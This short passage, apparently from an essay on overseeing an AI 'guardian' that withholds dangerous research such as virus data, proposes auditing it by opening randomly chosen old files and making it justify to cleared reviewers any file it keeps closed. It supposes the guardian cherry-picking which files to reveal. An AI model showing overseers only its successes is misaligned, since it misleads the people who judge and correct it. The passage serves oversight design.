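People could also check the guardian's judgment by opening its old files. If a new vaccine made a withheld virus harmless, outsiders could read everything the guardian had written about the virus and judge whether it had been right to withhold it. A guardian that chose which files to open would have an incentive to pick its successes, so people should choose files at random from all those older than an agreed age. The guardian should have to justify to cleared reviewers each file it would still keep closed.
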